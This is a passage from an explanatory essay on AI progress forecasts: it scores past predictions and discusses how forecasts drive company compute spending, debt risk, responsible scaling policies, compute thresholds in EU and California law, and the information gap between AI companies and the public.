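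AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

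The 65 percent figure depends heavily on how the authors combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Time horizons had grown at 104 percent of the pace implied by the authors' model, but at 66 percent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

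In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from dropping predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which had done badly, from the list. Revenue was by then well ahead of what the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

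Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead pushed their forecasts later during 2025, as Greenblatt did, then brought them forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was a judgment, which no measurement could have settled, that the milestone required a horizon of one year instead of three. The shorter requirement alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months.

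By August the group had three ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution alone multiplied the pace by 1.7. The group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November, even in its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions. All three methods relied on that model, so their similar dates were not fully independent evidence.

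The forecasters now all think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For one estimate, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. This moved the median date for replacing the best researchers to February 2027.

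That last estimate should be treated cautiously because it relies on the small fraction of simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model failed because of something it leaves out, its extreme cases may be no better a guide than its typical ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. The surprise may also be smaller than it seems. If the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80 percent share on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of only $1.3^{0.8}$, or about 1.2.

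### Extrapolation against expert judgment

Simple extrapolation clearly beat unaided intuition. Researchers who named dates for distant milestones did worst. Superforecasters, who are usually cautious about dramatic change, underestimated progress on most of the AI questions that Todd reviewed. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

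The record is much less clear when the experts extrapolate too. In the forecasts for the end of 2025, the survey respondents matched the fixed procedure on two benchmarks and beat it on the third, but many of them were extending trends themselves. Steinhardt's second forecast also combined trends with a list of likely improvements. Greenblatt's early expectation for 2025 and Cotra's March 2026 revision both departed from the recent trend on the basis of judgment, which apparently made them worse. But in January, Cotra would have done better to move further from the long-run trend.

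All these comparisons contain fewer independent tests than questions. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity together, so a forecaster who did not anticipate them underestimated progress in all three. If progress had slowed instead, cautious forecasters would have looked wise on just as many questions.

### Who chooses the forecasts

Reviewers can reach opposite conclusions by scoring different predictions. Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately collects the most prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed because they were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than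 any human by the end of 2025. Claims usually become prominent by being extreme, so this record is weak evidence about typical forecasts.

Grading a fixed list of predictions makes it harder to report only the successes. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions and grades them the following year. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. However, the same people choose the predictions and grade them, and the 48 percent hit rate means little without knowing how likely each event was.

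Forecasts that haven't come due are also hard to assess. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027, largely based on trends in compute and methods. It rates three predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that openly released models would fade, as clearly wrong. The AGI forecast, which made the essay famous, can't be scored until the end of 2027.

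The clearest demonstration comes from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, in which other people had set the questions beforehand. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis by a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, finds no overall bias across all the questions because errors in different categories canceled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

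## How forecasts shape the decisions of laboratories, safety researchers and governments

AI companies order chips, safety researchers choose projects and governments write laws years before the models they are planning for exist, so all of them have to rely on forecasts. Forecasting errors affect them differently. A company can end up with debts it can't repay if it expects too much progress, while a government that expects too little may have no rules in place when a dangerous model arrives.

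### Why companies pay for larger models

Scaling laws make a large training run a less risky investment. A developer can calculate the cost in advance, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that it can also estimate the return when something customers value improves smoothly as loss falls. To test this, they used language models as simple recommendation systems, which have obvious commercial value. Larger models made better recommendations, with almost no special training.

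The cost estimate is much more reliable than the estimate of the return. Loss predicts test scores only loosely, and no known law predicts sales from test scores. In the survey about 2025, forecasters were also most wrong about revenue.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and future models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for this work and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a November 2 securities filing reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

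Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The table shows how long the company would take to earn $895 billion in total from that starting point.

| Growth in revenue | Time to earn $895 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| Twofold a year | 3.3 years |
| 4.7-fold a year (the rate from July to September) | 2.0 years |
| Tenfold a year | 1.5 years |

This is only a rough gauge, because revenue also has to cover other costs and the payments are spread over time. Even so, the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use its models, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

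Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the danger of buying computing on the basis of forecast growth in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February. A data center takes one or two years to build and reserve, so a company must order computing before it knows its revenue. If revenue of $10 billion grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in two years, and a company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of computing. Revenue would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei said that a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

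In the same interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. That is a good record for a technical forecast, but by his calculation an error of one year is enough to ruin a company that bets everything on the predicted date.

Buying too little computing in advance is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and blamed it mainly on computing bought under short-term deals. Such deals cost much more than multi-year contracts, so the company has a reason to commit early even when it is unsure of demand.

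Lenders share the risk. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, an AI company buys chips with money the chip maker invested in it. Trouble at one company can then spread to its suppliers, investors and lenders.

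Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned that markets might overestimate AI's returns or that profits might arrive late (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). A delay alone can cause trouble because companies that borrowed to invest in AI owe interest on fixed dates. Some of them could fail even if AI eventually becomes as capable and profitable as investors expect.

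### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts that AI will improve attract money, which buys the compute that improves AI. They can therefore change how quickly companies move along a scaling law, though not the slope of the law itself. By a rough estimate based on Ho and colleagues' index, time horizons would grow 64-fold in two years if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, but only ninefold if compute stopped growing.

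The long, steady growth in compute has depended partly on investors' confidence. If they lost that confidence, growth could slow even without a technical obstacle. Skeptics who had caused the slowdown by withholding money would then appear to have predicted it.

Forecasts also attract competitors. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. By January 2022, organizations in China, South Korea, Israel, the United States and Britain had announced nine more language models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this spread partly to scaling laws, which had removed uncertainty, though they also mention prestige and scientific interest. The timing fits their explanation, but GPT-3 was also a very public demonstration, so scaling laws can't explain all of the spread.

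Companies have a stronger incentive to race if they expect AI to speed up AI research. A lead of a few months might then keep growing, which makes falling behind look much worse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, finds that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company expects to lose to its rivals without it and doesn't intend to slow down alone. Such a forecast can intensify a race even if it is wrong, as long as competitors believe it.

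A forecast of danger can lead people to act to prevent it. On November 30, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If a warning leads them to act and the disaster doesn't happen, the forecast will look mistaken even though it was useful. Such forecasts can be scored fairly only if they state what they assume about how developers and governments will respond.

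### Preparing for models that don't exist yet

Safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. If they work only on current models, their methods may be out of date by the time they are ready. Forecasts let them start on problems that future models may pose, such as how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic used a rough extrapolation to argue for starting safety work early. It attributed the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to 250 times more compute, and guessed that the best models of early 2023 used 50 times more compute than GPT-3. It expected compute to grow by a further factor of 1,000 over the next five years. From this it concluded that there was more than a 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

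The compute part of this forecast has held up. Fifty times GPT-3's compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 used roughly 32 times that amount a little over two years later, compared with the factor of about 25 implied by the forecast. The conclusion about human-level AI relied on the staff's intuition about how much a further jump would add. But the argument for preparing doesn't depend on an accurate date, since a 10 percent chance of something so dangerous justifies a lot of work.

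Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the largest models, and gives this as a major reason the company exists. Some dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only if the models are capable enough, such as having two models debate so that a person can judge the answer. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change with scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic thinks only experiments on large models will provide convincing evidence of the danger.

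Ganguli and colleagues found a harm that grew with model size. They asked models to predict whether defendants in Florida would commit another crime, though they think nobody should use language models for this. Above about 12 billion parameters, the models became increasingly biased, wrongly labeling Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. When the question mentioned race, the largest model made this mistake 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for the commercial software that courts had used. Tests on small models alone would have missed this. However, the largest model had only 52 billion parameters, so the example supports testing at several sizes more than it supports building the world's largest model.

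The risk in Anthropic's strategy is that a company has to build frontier models to study them, which may make dangerous models arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous models would otherwise arrive in ten years, and that a year of safety research on frontier models achieves twice as much as a year on smaller ones. Five years of frontier research would then achieve as much as ten years of the alternative, so the strategy would produce more safety research in total if it brought dangerous models forward by less than five years. If frontier research were only 20 percent more productive, the limit would be 1.7 years. Both limits are generous, because they leave out the time that governments and the public would also lose.

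Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it only for research, and began releasing models once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That restraint is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic can argue that others would have reached the same point anyway. The dispute is mainly about whether that is true, which no one can test.

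Researchers can avoid some of this cost by training a dangerous tendency, such as deception, into a small model and measuring how it changes with size. Anthropic hoped to use such experiments to anticipate sudden changes. But extrapolating a tendency has the same problems as extrapolating an ability, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists sudden change with scale among its limitations.

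### Deciding when to test a model

A company safety framework describes dangerous abilities, how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will use if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Several early frameworks set the timing of tests by scaling trends. They measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The table shows how often each rule would require a test at that pace and at twice that pace.

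| Original framework | Test when effective compute has grown | Time between tests | Time at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |

The advantage of such a rule is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, because finetuning can add abilities with little compute.

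A company also needs a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would detect a dangerous ability at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would appear. Tests were to be run after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the sixfold margin left a little room to spare. But the plan was weak against abilities that appear abruptly, as some do. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method, designed to predict such jumps, gave warning only 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute, less than the sixfold margin.

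OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025 in favor of testing every frontier model it planned to release and any internal agent that substantially advanced the frontier. Anthropic's policy has changed even more. Kaplan (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the original policy implicitly required the company to pause training if scaling outpaced its safety measures. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could still release a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

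Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. One of its thresholds concerns the pace of progress. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if all of the following hold:

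- Overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also at least double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over three or more model generations without such help.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold. METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is too close to the threshold and too uncertain for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

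Crossing the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. The company plans to strengthen security, record and analyze all critical development work, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

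GovAI, a research center on AI governance, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to maintain promises it won't fulfill. That is reasonable, but a threshold is a weaker safeguard if the company can cross it and keep training. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Laws that count training compute

Governments must decide which developers to supervise before a harmful model appears. The European Union and California both use training compute to make that decision.

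The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

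More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, through misuse or by acting in ways its developers didn't intend. New dangers are therefore likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Compute is also a practical basis for a threshold, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and can count it without running any tests. A high threshold spares universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

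The two thresholds cover different models:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU threshold | Above the California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Gemini Ultra | About 5 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra could have taken anywhere from 10²⁵ operations, right at the EU threshold, to 2.5 × 10²⁶, well above California's. With estimates this uncertain, outsiders can't always tell which models the laws cover.

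Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds. In one of Hooker's examples, Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, was outperformed the following year by Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the $6ND$ rule Llama took about a fifth of the compute.

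If methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover. Zhang and colleagues' results for models with 13 billion parameters show that this can happen quickly in a single subject, mathematics. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below both thresholds.

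Hooker also points out that a model can do more when it uses extra compute while running, and neither threshold counts that compute. A threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

These objections are decisive against using compute to measure danger, but less so against using it to choose which models to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the second use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute should be an initial filter, after which regulators should rely on tests of what the model can do. Both laws also allow corrections. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk and can change the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. California requires a yearly review of its definitions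 from 2027.

A threshold of this kind may cover a harmless model, which causes some unnecessary testing and paperwork for the developer. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may then be required to test it at all. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Adjusting a threshold sensibly would require a forecast, and AI companies hold most of the data needed for a good one.

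### What only the companies can see

A frontier developer knows the loss of its current training runs, the scores of its unreleased models and how much its own staff rely on AI. Outsiders see a new model when the company releases it, which may be months later. This gap already existed in early 2022, when, according to Ganguli and colleagues, the largest language models that anyone could download for free were 10 to 100 times smaller than those in industry.

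Faster progress widens the gap between what a company knows about AI capabilities and what the public knows. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that tests its models six months before the public can is about 1.7 doublings ahead, so the horizons it measures are more than three times as long. Pausing releases, as Anthropic did in November, protects the public from a model that isn't ready, but it also widens this gap if the company keeps training.

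When AI companies can foresee capabilities better than outsiders can, investors may lend too much or too little, safety researchers may prepare for the wrong problems, and legislators may write rules for models that are already out of date. A company can also choose which trends to publish. It might publish a fast one to impress investors or a slow one to reassure regulators. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was made public without most of its key evidence.

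Financial disclosure shows that companies can reveal more when the law requires it. The public learned about the $895 billion because Anthropic wanted to sell shares and had to tell investors what it owed. No comparable rule makes a company publish how quickly its unreleased models are improving. SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the summaries are not public.

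In 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a company should tell the public when it first sees a major new capability in a model, even if it hasn't released that model. The two disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be, which suggests that people can support disclosure without sharing a forecast. Davidson wants companies to publish data on algorithmic efficiency, which would help with a different problem, that better methods depend on growing compute. Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to fund computing for academics so that more people could study large models directly. They compared the cost with the $5 billion spent building the Large Hadron Collider.

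Anthropic says it will publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Any rule about pace would need an agreed way to measure it. The most useful disclosures would be dated scores for internal models on a fixed set of tests, the compute used to train each model, and predictions registered before training began. Outsiders could then check a company's forecasts as well as its results.

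Companies object that publishing such figures would help their competitors. It could also intensify the race, because evidence that one laboratory is accelerating would give its rivals and their investors a reason to spend more. Confidential reports to a government would reduce both problems, but independent researchers still could not check the numbers. Delaying publication by several months would be a compromise, but at the current pace a forecast based on figures that old would already be out of date.
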